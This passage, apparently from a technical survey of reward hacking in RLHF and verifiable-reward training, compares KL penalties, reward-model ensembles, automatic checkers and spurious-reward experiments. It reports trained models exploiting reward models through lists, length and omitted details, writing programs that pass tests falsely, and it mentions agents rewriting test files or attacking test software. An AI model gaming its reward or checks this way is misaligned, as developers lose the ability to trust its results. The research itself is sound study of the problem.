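Occupancy penalties did not always outperform action penalties. The table's occupancy figures count states and actions together, but the team also tried counting states alone. In the traffic simulation, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, worse than the −1.29 for a chi-squared penalty on actions. The team also chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

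When a chatbot gives one response to each prompt, the whole response counts as one action, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. The chatbot experiment could therefore compare only KL with chi-squared. The median true reward, as scored by a larger reward model, was 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared, compared with 16.37 for the base policy.

Results varied much more between runs with a KL penalty than between runs with a chi-squared penalty. A separate language model compared the trained policies' answers with the base policy's. With the KL penalty, the trained policy won between 11.9% and 53.8% of comparisons, and the team attributes the low end to reward hacking in one run. With the chi-squared penalty, it won between 52.0% and 54.0%. The KL runs used the same target and KL coefficient and differed only in random seed, so a developer who ran the training once could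 have concluded either that the target resists reward hacking or that it doesn't.

### Unhackable for which policies?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier definition of reward hacking that doesn't use a base policy or a correlation. It calls a target and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, not counting ties. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising the target's score can never lower the true reward. The definition is relative to a particular environment and a particular set of allowed policies.

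Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the target gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must either clean or skip each room, without randomizing, this target is unhackable. It scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the kitchen, though the two have equal true value, but it never scores a plan above one with higher true value.

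If the robot can choose at random, the target becomes hackable even though its scores haven't changed. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and cleans nothing otherwise has an average score of 0.5 and an average true value of 0.5. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a score of 0 and a true value of 1. The target therefore ranks the first policy above the second, although the second has the higher true value.

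Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If the allowed set contains all stochastic policies, meaning all those that may choose actions at random, then a target is unhackable only in two cases. Either it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or one of the two rewards is constant across all policies. (The paper's abstract mentions only constant rewards, but the formal result includes both cases.)

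If the target and the true reward point in different directions, some direction raises one and lowers the other. A policy that gives every action some probability can be changed slightly in that direction. The same argument applies to any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction, such as the set of all policies that score close to the maximum on the target. Allowing only policies that do well on the target is therefore not enough to make the target unhackable.

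A finite set of policies may not allow such small moves. Skalse and colleagues show that there are then unhackable targets that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only increase in one direction, increase in the other, or stay constant, so a target cannot partly agree with the true reward. The theorem shows that some unhackable target exists, but not that the developer's target is one.

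Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimization, unless developers stop optimizing reward functions. They acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts policies with a high true reward and a low target score even if training for the target would never find them, so a hackable target may cause no harm.

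Target B in the three-answer example is hackable in this sense. Always giving the second answer has a B score of 0.500 and a true value of 0.600. Giving the first answer 49% of the time and the third 51% lowers the B score slightly, to 0.499, but raises the true value to 0.645. Yet true reward never fell under exponential tilting toward B. Target A, which did far more damage when optimization was unlimited, is unhackable if the system can give only the first two answers, even when it mixes them at random.

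## Ensembles of reward models: a better target or a tighter limit?

Quantilizers and early-stopping rules limit the optimizer without changing the target. Developers can also replace a single reward model with an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores they combine into one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and three colleagues compare three ways of combining the scores.

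- Mean scoring takes the average of the members' scores.
- Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score that any member gives.
- Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the average and subtracts w times the variance of the members' scores, where the developer chooses w.

If five members score an answer 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, mean scoring gives 0.7 and worst-case scoring gives 0.3. The variance is 0.044, so uncertainty-weighted scoring with w = 0.5 gives 0.678.

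All three rules change the target. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring also act somewhat like a limit on the optimizer. Reward models' scores tend to differ most on answers unlike those in their training data, so these two conservative rules leave the optimizer less to gain from moving toward such answers.

### What averaging does and what a disagreement penalty does

Averaging reduces errors that are particular to one member. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the variance of the averaged error as

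σ² · ( 1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J )

for J members whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. With five members and independent errors, a fifth of the variance remains. With a correlation of 0.5, 60% remains, and no number of members can bring it below half. In one of their experiments, four judges reduced the variance only as much as 1.5 independent judges would have. That may be too gloomy, because they measured the errors against another model, and its own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

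They also prove a bound for best-of-n when the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Apart from a constant offset for each prompt, the chosen draft's score exceeds its true value by at most √(2v·ln n) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound for one member at 32 drafts equals the bound for five members at about 320 drafts and for unlimited members at 1,024. An ensemble of this kind therefore withstands more optimization than a single member, but not an unlimited amount.

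Averaging also changes how far the policy moves under a given KL penalty. Suppose the true reward and each member's error are independent and normal, all with variance 1. A single member's scores then have variance 2, and the average of five members' scores has variance 1.2. Under exact tilting with coefficient λ, the policy moves 1/λ² nats with the single member and 0.6/λ² nats with the ensemble, but the true reward rises by 1/λ in both cases. A comparison at equal coefficients would therefore show no gain in true reward from using the ensemble, even though the ensemble gains 29% more true reward when both policies move the same distance.

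A disagreement penalty, by contrast, does not depend on whether an answer is good. Under exact tilting, it multiplies an answer's probability by exp(−w·v/λ) before rescaling, where v is now the variance of the members' scores for that answer. With w = 0.5, v = 0.04 and λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.135. An excellent unfamiliar answer and a terrible one get the same factor if the members disagree about them equally. The penalty keeps the policy among answers that the members agree on, so the policy loses any good answers elsewhere. For a single reward model, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a distance penalty as a penalty on reward uncertainty. The distance is measured from the starting model's typical responses, in the reward model's internal features.

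Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, tie the target and the limit together even more closely. They treat the reward r of an answer as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can make it worse but pays a KL cost for doing so. The resulting score is

−λ · ln( average of exp(−r/λ) ).

This becomes mean scoring when λ is very large and worst-case scoring when λ approaches zero. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, it equals the mean minus w times the variance, which is uncertainty-weighted scoring with w = 1/(2λ). Hahami and colleagues use the policy's KL coefficient for λ for simplicity, but note that the two need not be equal.

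Suppose eight of ten members score an answer 1 and two score it 0, so the variance is 0.16.

| KL coefficient | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −7.20 |

With this rule, lowering the coefficient both loosens the limit and makes the target more pessimistic. Runs at different coefficients therefore have different targets, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the limit. The normal approximation can also give scores far below every member's, and with five members the variance estimate it relies on has a relative error of about 71%. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the rule in training.

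### Coste's experiments

Coste's team applied the gold-reward method from the 2022 scaling experiments to open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The team usually trained the reward models on 46,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. Because human annotators often disagree, the team also made a version with 25% of the labels wrong.

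Each ensemble normally had five reward models, trained from the same pretrained model on the same data. They differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. Ensembles of four and five performed similarly, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

For best-of-n, the team drew up to 12,500 answers, or about 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter models, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy labels. Both used the same n, so this is good evidence that the ensembles were a better target. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues found holds however the target is fitted to the comparisons, so in their model an ensemble trained on the same data can get closer to the ceiling but can't raise it.

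Gold reward never fell under the two conservative rules, but it fell under mean scoring when the labels were noisy. The result with clean labels is weaker evidence of resistance, because overoptimization was hard to observe in that range without label noise, even with single models.

The PPO results depend much more on the KL penalty. Most runs lasted 3,000 steps.

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Worst-case or uncertainty-weighted ensemble |
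|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gold reward rises, then falls | Gold reward still falls, but less |
| 0.01 | Gold reward still falls | No fall, and no notable loss of performance |
| 0.2 | No fall, but a significant loss of performance | Final gold reward at least as high as with a single model |

The experiment supports the conclusion that conservative scoring made a much smaller penalty coefficient sufficient. It does not show that ensembles prevent overoptimization. The middle row alone might suggest that they do, but the top row contradicts it, and the single model's result at 0.01 shows that the small penalty was not enough by itself either. The smaller coefficient also doesn't translate directly into a twentyfold looser limit, because the scoring rules give scores with different spreads.

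The same problem affects a longer run of 10,000 steps, where the ensembles' gold reward stayed high. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* concludes that ensembling removes the need for early stopping. But this run had a KL penalty of 0.01, and without a penalty the same kind of ensemble had overoptimized in less than a third of the time. A penalized policy can also stop moving away from the base policy, after which further steps add little optimization.

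Light optimization had the opposite effect for the largest reward models, where it understated the ensembles' advantage as a target. The policy moved more slowly with these models, and the advantage became clearer when the team extended training from 3,000 to 6,000 steps.

The team also measured how much the members disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO under mean scoring, but only about 20% under uncertainty-weighted scoring. This is consistent with the penalty keeping the policy close to outputs like those the reward models were trained on. The same result would also occur if the penalty only removed exploits of individual members, so the measurement doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

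A design that needs less compute also helped in a similar experiment. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a reward model with three scoring layers on a shared network and reports less overoptimization than with an ordinary reward model over 15 epochs of PPO.

### Different seeds and shared mistakes

Labels from a gold model leave out the quirks of human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) instead trained their reward models on human judgements for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and assisting users. For a third task, writing news summaries that agree with the article, they used data on whether one text follows from another.

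They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model into five reward models, using different seeds. A fine-tuning ensemble combines five reward models built from the same pretrained model, as in Coste's experiments, while a pretraining ensemble combines five that were each built from a different one.

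Preference training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each model's scores can be shifted by a different constant. If one member's scores were always five points lower than the others', worst-case scoring would always use that member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training objective that encourages the two scores in each preference pair to sum to zero.

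The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but their scores differed on the answers that optimization selected. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 higher than a random summary. Other models with the same pretraining scored the choice 1.96 higher, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 higher. About 11% of the original rise was specific to the fine-tuning seed, and another 13% to the pretrained model. This calculation still counts errors shared by all the models as improvement.

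Best-of-64 sampling compared the targets at equal n. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the base policy in 85.3% of cases when the summary was chosen using a single 3-billion-parameter model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually worked as well as the conservative rules, or nearly as well.

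With PPO, the advantage again depended on the penalty. The table shows the larger reward model's average score on the assistant task, using 220-million-parameter reward models and mean scoring.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.636 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| 0.1 | 1.432 | 1.497 | 1.506 |
| 0.05 | 1.028 | 1.503 | 1.750 |
| 0.025 | −0.349 | 0.041 | 1.220 |

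Pretraining five models from scratch seems hardly worth the effort at a KL coefficient of 0.1, but at 0.025 it makes the difference between a good policy and a bad one, although even the pretraining ensemble has passed its peak. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the single model and the pretraining ensemble both scored 0.759 at 0.3, while at 0.01 the single model scored 2.245 and the ensemble 2.651. The calculation with normal errors gave a similar tie at equal coefficients, so the tie at 0.3 is not evidence that the targets were equally good. The paper's plots against KL divergence show a better trade-off for the pretraining ensembles.

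The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the smaller ones, so it probably shared some of their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that was not trained on the preference data, showed more reward hacking in the PPO runs.

Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five exploits that survived even in the pretraining ensembles.

- In the assistant task, about half of the answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data.
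- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled in length.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out more of the numbers.

People slightly preferred Reddit summaries that were longer and copied more text, and the reward models extended those preferences far beyond the examples people had judged. Leaving out details is an easy way to avoid factual errors, so all the models for the news task rewarded it. Ensembles gave only small improvements on that task.

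A disagreement penalty can't detect errors that all the members share. Suppose every member overrates lists by the same amount. They would give exactly these scores if lists really were that much better, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the members' scores can distinguish the two cases. For shared errors, an ensemble neither improves the target nor limits the optimizer.

Collecting judgements of the policy's new answers can expose errors that the reward models in an ensemble share. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports experiments with retraining the reward model over several rounds. Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked much better than the other approaches, but a little overoptimization remained after four rounds.

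### Do the two papers conflict?

Eisenstein and colleagues' results mostly agree with Coste's, although they call their conclusions more negative. Both teams found that ensembles are better targets under best-of-n, and both saw PPO overoptimize against ensembles when the penalty was weak enough. They disagree about whether a small penalty prevents this, but their experiments on that question differed in both target and optimizer.

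| | Coste's experiments | Eisenstein's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the training labels | A gold reward model, sometimes with random errors | Human preferences, or labels for factual consistency |
| Ensemble members | Same pretraining | Same or different pretraining |
| Main judge | The model that supplied the labels | A larger reward model and PaLM 2 |
| Largest best-of-n | 12,500 drafts, about 8.4 nats | 64 drafts, about 3.2 nats |
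| PPO training | Usually 3,000 steps | 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence |

The coefficients in the two papers aren't comparable because the reward models' scores have different scales. PPO training to near convergence also explores different policies than a shorter run does. A policy partway through training may have a lower target score than the best policy at the same KL divergence, so it may have exploited the target less.

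Coste's gold model also can't reveal mistakes that it makes itself. In one of the paper's sample answers, the policy trained with uncertainty-weighted scoring places Seattle's main airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Five small reward models with the same pretraining probably have the same gaps in their knowledge of geography. The samples from the conservative rules, which the paper presents as strong, are still much less repetitive than those from single reward models.

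### A comparison that would separate the effects

To find out how much of the benefit comes from averaging and how much from avoiding disagreement, developers could train policies on four scores:

1. one member's score;
2. the same member's score minus w times the ensemble's variance;
3. the average score;
4. the average score minus w times the ensemble's variance.

The second score uses the disagreement penalty but not averaging, and the third uses only averaging. Neither Coste's team nor Eisenstein's included the second score.

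The developers would compare the four policies at equal KL divergence, not at equal coefficients.

They should also compare the policies at equal rises in the target's score, measured in standard deviations under the base policy because the raw scales differ. At equal rises, an ensemble should yield a higher true reward than a single model if its errors are smaller, and the same true reward if it only makes the score harder to raise. In the example with normal errors, raising the score by one standard deviation raises the true reward by 0.71 standard deviations with one member and 0.91 with five.

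Training would have to continue past the peak of each true-reward curve, with a judge that doesn't share the members' training data.

Recent theory tends to study the target and the limit together. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling mitigates reward hacking, and that reward errors do more damage as the KL penalty gets weaker. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses worst-case scoring for a method that trains directly on preference pairs. It also keeps a KL penalty in the objective, so its guarantee applies to the scoring and the penalty together.

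Afrin and Shihab ran a closely matched comparison under light optimization. From five judges, they formed all 31 possible panels of one to five members. Every panel chose among the same drafts, up to 32 for each of 320 mathematics problems, and the true goal was a correct final answer. Because the panels shared the same drafts, differences between them came from their scores, not from how far the optimizer could go.

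On the 120 test problems, the full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Its scores also overstated quality by 0.107 less on the judges' common scale. Less inflated scores did not always mean better choices. The best single judge overstated quality clearly more than the five-judge average did, but the difference in how often they chose correctly was within the margin of error.

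The disagreement penalty showed no clear benefit over plain averaging, leading to one more correct choice in 120 with 32 drafts. The model that wrote the drafts solved only about 3% of the problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The search also reached only about 2.5 nats. Coste's team searched up to 8.4 nats and found that mean scoring failed with noisy labels, while the conservative rules did not. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the assumed range throughout the search. They warn that this condition can fail when the policy is being trained.

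## Automatic checkers against learned reward models

An ensemble of reward models can't correct mistakes that all its members share. For some tasks, developers can avoid learned reward models. They can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, use software to check a formal proof, or run unit tests on a program, which compare its output with the expected output for a few inputs. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

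Checkers have advantages as targets. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often assume RLVR is robust against reward hacking. However, many of the results that seem to support this assumption come from experiments that also changed the optimizer or could not have detected an exploit.

### Checkers as targets

An automatic checker has little noise, since it nearly always gives the same answer the same score. It also has stronger causal anchoring than a learned reward model, because a confident tone or extra length doesn't make a wrong number pass, although a lucky guess can. Limiting scores to 0 or 1 rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but clipping a reward model's scores would do the same.

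The coverage of automatic checkers is more doubtful, because unit tests try only a few inputs and matching a final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers alone. As the model made more attempts at each problem, the share of problems it answered correctly at least once kept growing. The share it answered correctly with sound reasoning at least once was much lower and seemed to level off by 64 attempts.

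Even a complete check of the solution doesn't ensure sound reasoning. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) used two combinatorial problems whose solutions software can check in full. Training improved the scores under several reward designs, but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics. This may be a Goodhart failure if the developer wants a method that works on other problems, but not if they only want correct answers to these ones.

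Whether a system can manipulate its checker depends on what the system can access. A model that only outputs a number can't change the answer key, but a coding agent with access to the test files might rewrite the tests, which Wang and colleagues list as a type of exploit.

Scores of 0 and 1 also keep optimization from favoring exploits over correct programs. Suppose the base policy solves a programming problem 20% of the time, and 1% of the time writes a false pass, a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Exponential tilting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and best-of-n doesn't favor one passing program over another. However strong the optimization, 4.8% of passing programs are false passes. On a harder problem, where the base policy writes correct programs 0.1% of the time and false passes 1% of the time, the share is 91%.

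Training without a KL penalty can change these proportions, because a policy that always writes false passes scores 1, the same as a policy that always solves the problem. With a small KL penalty, the best policy keeps the base policy's mix of passing programs.

### DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO

The best-known case for checkers comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek trained its forerunner, R1-Zero, using only rules that checked final answers and formatting. It explained that neural reward models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. Only the first reason concerns the target. DeepSeek changed the target but kept a KL penalty in the training objective.

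Later recipes removed the penalty. DAPO, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, also uses rule-based rewards. Its developers argued that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. They also raised the cap on how much a single round of training can increase a token's probability.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) also trained without a KL penalty in *Spurious Rewards*. They cited earlier results that were better without one, and they wanted to avoid a confounding factor. They also assumed that drifting from the base policy matters less when rewards are verifiable, which treats the target as Goodhart-resistant enough to make the KL penalty unnecessary.

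A recipe like DAPO differs from ordinary RLHF in its target, its limit and usually its tasks, so we can't tell from its results how much the checker contributed. A good result under a loosened limit is still better evidence for a target than a good result under a tight one. But developers usually measure success with the same kind of check they used in training, so false passes count as successes. To separate the effects, they could train on the same problems with a checker and with a learned reward model, each with and without a KL penalty, and judge all four policies by a more thorough test not used in training.

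### Gains from random rewards

Shao's team varied the target much more drastically. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with five different rewards and kept the other settings the same. They then tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Before training, the model had scored 49.4% on this set.

| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain after 300 steps (percentage points) |
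|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward has no relation to the true goal, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. A developer who ran only the correct-answer version would probably have credited all 29.1 points to the checker. If the effects simply add up, the random control suggests that knowing the right answers added about 8 points on this test.

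Random rewards given with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 also led to large gains, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, all answers got the same reward, so the updates were zero and the model didn't change.

The results did not carry over to other model families. Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random and incorrect rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct answers. Shao's team also tried two published methods that train with very little supervision, which worked consistently on Qwen models but often gave no gain elsewhere. Whether a target looks useful can therefore depend on the base policy.

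### What the random rewards amplified

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers before training, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for a little under half of the observed gain. The rest must have another cause, such as less repetition, which Shao's team also observed.

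Changing the prompt had a similar effect without any training. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that Qwen scored 19.4 points higher with a prompt unrelated to the task than with its default prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a question, also lowered the base model's score considerably. They attribute much of the apparent gain from training to the model adapting to the template. The true-reward curve therefore started artificially low, which left room for almost any change to raise the score.

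Writing Python doesn't help every model. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was correct 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Making it write code more often would lower its score.

### How clipping favours likely answers

The remaining question is how random rewards could push the model in any consistent direction. The experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to each question (16 here) and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. With random rewards, answers are above or below average by chance, so the increases and decreases should cancel out on average.

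Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, upsets this balance. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answers. With the usual setting of 0.2, an update that would raise the probability has no effect once R is above 1.2, and an update that would lower it has no effect once R is below 0.8. Under random rewards, the average effect is therefore:

- upward when R is below 0.8, because only the increases still work;
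- zero when R is between 0.8 and 1.2, because increases and decreases cancel;
- downward when R is above 1.2, because only the decreases still work.

Clipping pushes a token with a probability of 0.02 downward once its probability rises above 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to rise above 1.02 to be pushed downward, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it upward. Clipping is meant to limit how far each update moves the policy, but over many updates it also makes the model more likely to do what it already tended to do.

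Shao's team tested this explanation by removing clipping in three ways, and none produced a reliable gain from random rewards over 650 steps. The test is imperfect because two of the methods changed the batch sizes, which cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. The third removed clipping from the training code, which made the results vary widely between random seeds, and some runs did well by chance. The first version of the paper did not settle on an exact mechanism, but the revised version of February 2026 presents clipping as the explanation.

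*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a related account in which clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over its options. Lower entropy can help a model whose most likely answers are good, but it can also make a model keep giving poor ones.

### Leaked test questions

Wu's team suspected that the model's most frequent answers were often correct because its training data had included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced none of the endings and answered 2% correctly.

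The team then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 and 10 steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and the model improved little or not at all. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards succeed because of contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. The evidence of contamination on MATH-500 is strong, but the arithmetic experiment used a different kind of problem as well as new questions. Its correct reward also depended on how close a response was to the answer, instead of being 0 or 1. For an expected answer of 8586.0004, a response of 8586.5 gets about 0.75 and a response of 8600 about 0.50. A habit that helps with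 competition problems might not help with long decimal calculations, even if no test questions had leaked.

*Spurious Rewards* contains evidence both for and against memorization. On a 2024 competition exam, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On the 2025 exam, whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy on familiar problems with the numbers changed, which it couldn't have done by repeating memorized answers.

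Later work has not settled the dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training questions were uncontaminated, since their sources are not among those listed for Qwen2.5-Math. Wu's completion test, however, concerns the benchmark rather than the training questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the model, but it assumes part of what is in dispute by counting questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards.

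Clipping and contamination are compatible explanations, and Wu's team combines them. Clipping strengthens answers that are already likely, and leaked questions make the correct answers likely. Under both explanations, the reward supplied no information. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random and similar rewards as routine controls. In a test of a checker, such a control shows how much of the gain would have occurred without the checker.

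### Execution against a learned verifier

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compares a checker and a learned model more directly. Each task has a hidden program made of four simple operations on whole numbers, such as adding 1, doubling or squaring. A candidate program's gold reward is the share of eight inputs on which its output matches the hidden program's. One target, the execution checker, runs the candidate and computes exactly this share. The other is a simple statistical model, fitted to 1,000 random programs per task, that predicts the share from the candidate's length and counts of its operations and adjacent pairs of operations.

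Best-of-n then selected programs for 60 tasks using each target. With one draw, the average gold reward was 0.079. With the execution checker, it rose steadily to 0.831 at n = 2,048. With the learned verifier, it peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.104 at n = 2,048, while the verifier's score kept rising. The optimizer was the same for both targets at every n, so the difference comes from the targets. This comparison therefore isolates the target's effect much better than one between RLHF and DAPO.

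However, the execution checker's curve could not have turned down, because its score is the gold reward and the best of 2,048 programs is on average at least as good as the best of 512. The 0.831 measures how often random sampling finds a good program, not how well the checker represents some further goal. The learned verifier could fail, and it did, so its curve is more informative.

It was also a very weak verifier, and a larger replication gave a milder result. The replication used a language with about 10 billion possible programs and drew up to 4,096 candidates. With a weak verifier, gold reward peaked at 0.191 and ended at 0.184, which could be a chance difference. With a stronger verifier, whose scores correlated with gold reward at 0.77, gold reward rose throughout, from 0.056 to 0.357. At n = 4,096, the stronger verifier still reached only 59% of the execution checker's gold reward.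 Learned verifiers were worse targets in both experiments, but the collapse occurred only in the smaller one.

The researchers also asked two language models to judge real programs without running them, and used unit tests as the gold reward. On one set of problems, the weaker judge's picks scored 83.5% of the best available gold reward when it chose among 2 drafts, and 72.9% when it chose among 32. The stronger judge's score fell from 85.5% to 82.1%, a drop within the margin of error. Choosing among 32 drafts is light optimization, about 2.5 nats by the standard formula, so the stronger judge's result is weak evidence about how it would perform in a training run.

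### Can selection show that a checker is safe?

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* proposes training systems to state predictions and rewarding them based on what happens. Reddy M and Karmakar claim that "Reality is the unique reward function that cannot be gamed, only predicted." The best-of-n comparison doesn't support this claim, because it could not have revealed manipulation.

The programs in the experiment can only transform a number. None of their operations can read the expected outputs, detect a test or interfere with the checker, so even an unlimited search would find no way to cheat. Manipulability was zero because of these restrictions, so the result doesn't show whether a checker would resist manipulation by a system with access to files and tools. A directed search that repeatedly modified the programs also reached a gold reward of 0.869 with the execution checker, but it used the same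 restricted language.

A richer language would help only if the base policy already wrote exploits often enough for one to appear in the sample. A sample of 2,048 answers would almost certainly miss an exploit that occurs once in a million. Reinforcement learning also has to find the exploit first, but it can then make the exploit more likely in the next round, and twenty doublings would raise its probability from one in a million to nearly one.

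Another problem is that the gold reward is the check itself, so a program that gives the right output for all eight inputs counts as fully correct even if it is wrong for every other input. Detecting such gaps in coverage requires a second, more thorough test that is not used for selection.

Selection can reveal errors in a target when an independent gold reward is available. For each problem, the researchers picked the one of 32 ordinary drafts that the weaker language-model judge overrated most. The judge scored these drafts 0.53 above the gold reward on average. When the researchers asked a model to write deceptive code, the judge's scores were 0.21 below the gold reward, partly because most of that code worked. Selection was therefore a good way to find the judge's mistakes, but the researchers needed the test results to recognize them.

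Later in the paper, Reddy M and Karmakar concede that a system could attack the software that runs the tests, manipulate whatever the reward measures, delay the outcome, or make only easy predictions. None of the deceptive programs they found attacked the test software, but they expect more capable systems to do so. If "reality" means the true goal, the claim is true by definition, but developers can only train on measurements of that goal, and those can be wrong.

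### When a model trains against the target

The paper also reports four reinforcement learning runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes Python programs. The runs used the same algorithm, number of steps and small KL coefficient, but different rewards. One used a simple learned reward model throughout. Two refitted that model every 25 steps with new labels for a tenth of the recent programs. The labels came from unit tests in one run and from a language-model judge in the other. The fourth run used the unit tests themselves as the reward. The table shows the average share of tests passed over a window of training steps.

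| Reward | Best window | Final window | Target's score in final window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.617 | 0.063 | 0.615 |
| Reward model refitted to a judge's labels | 0.635 | 0.288 | 0.530 |
| Reward model refitted to test results | 0.665 | 0.397 | 0.528 |
| Unit tests | 0.687 | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The final results are much better for the unit tests than for the fixed reward model, but their best windows differ by only 0.07. Stopping early would again have hidden most of the difference between the targets.

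The run with unit tests also ended well below its best window. This can't be overoptimization, because the target's score and the gold reward are the same number, so they fell together. Training may have become unstable, or the best window may partly reflect luck, since the maximum of a noisy series tends to be too high. Either could also explain some of the decline in the other runs, so the fixed reward model may not have caused all of the decline in its run.

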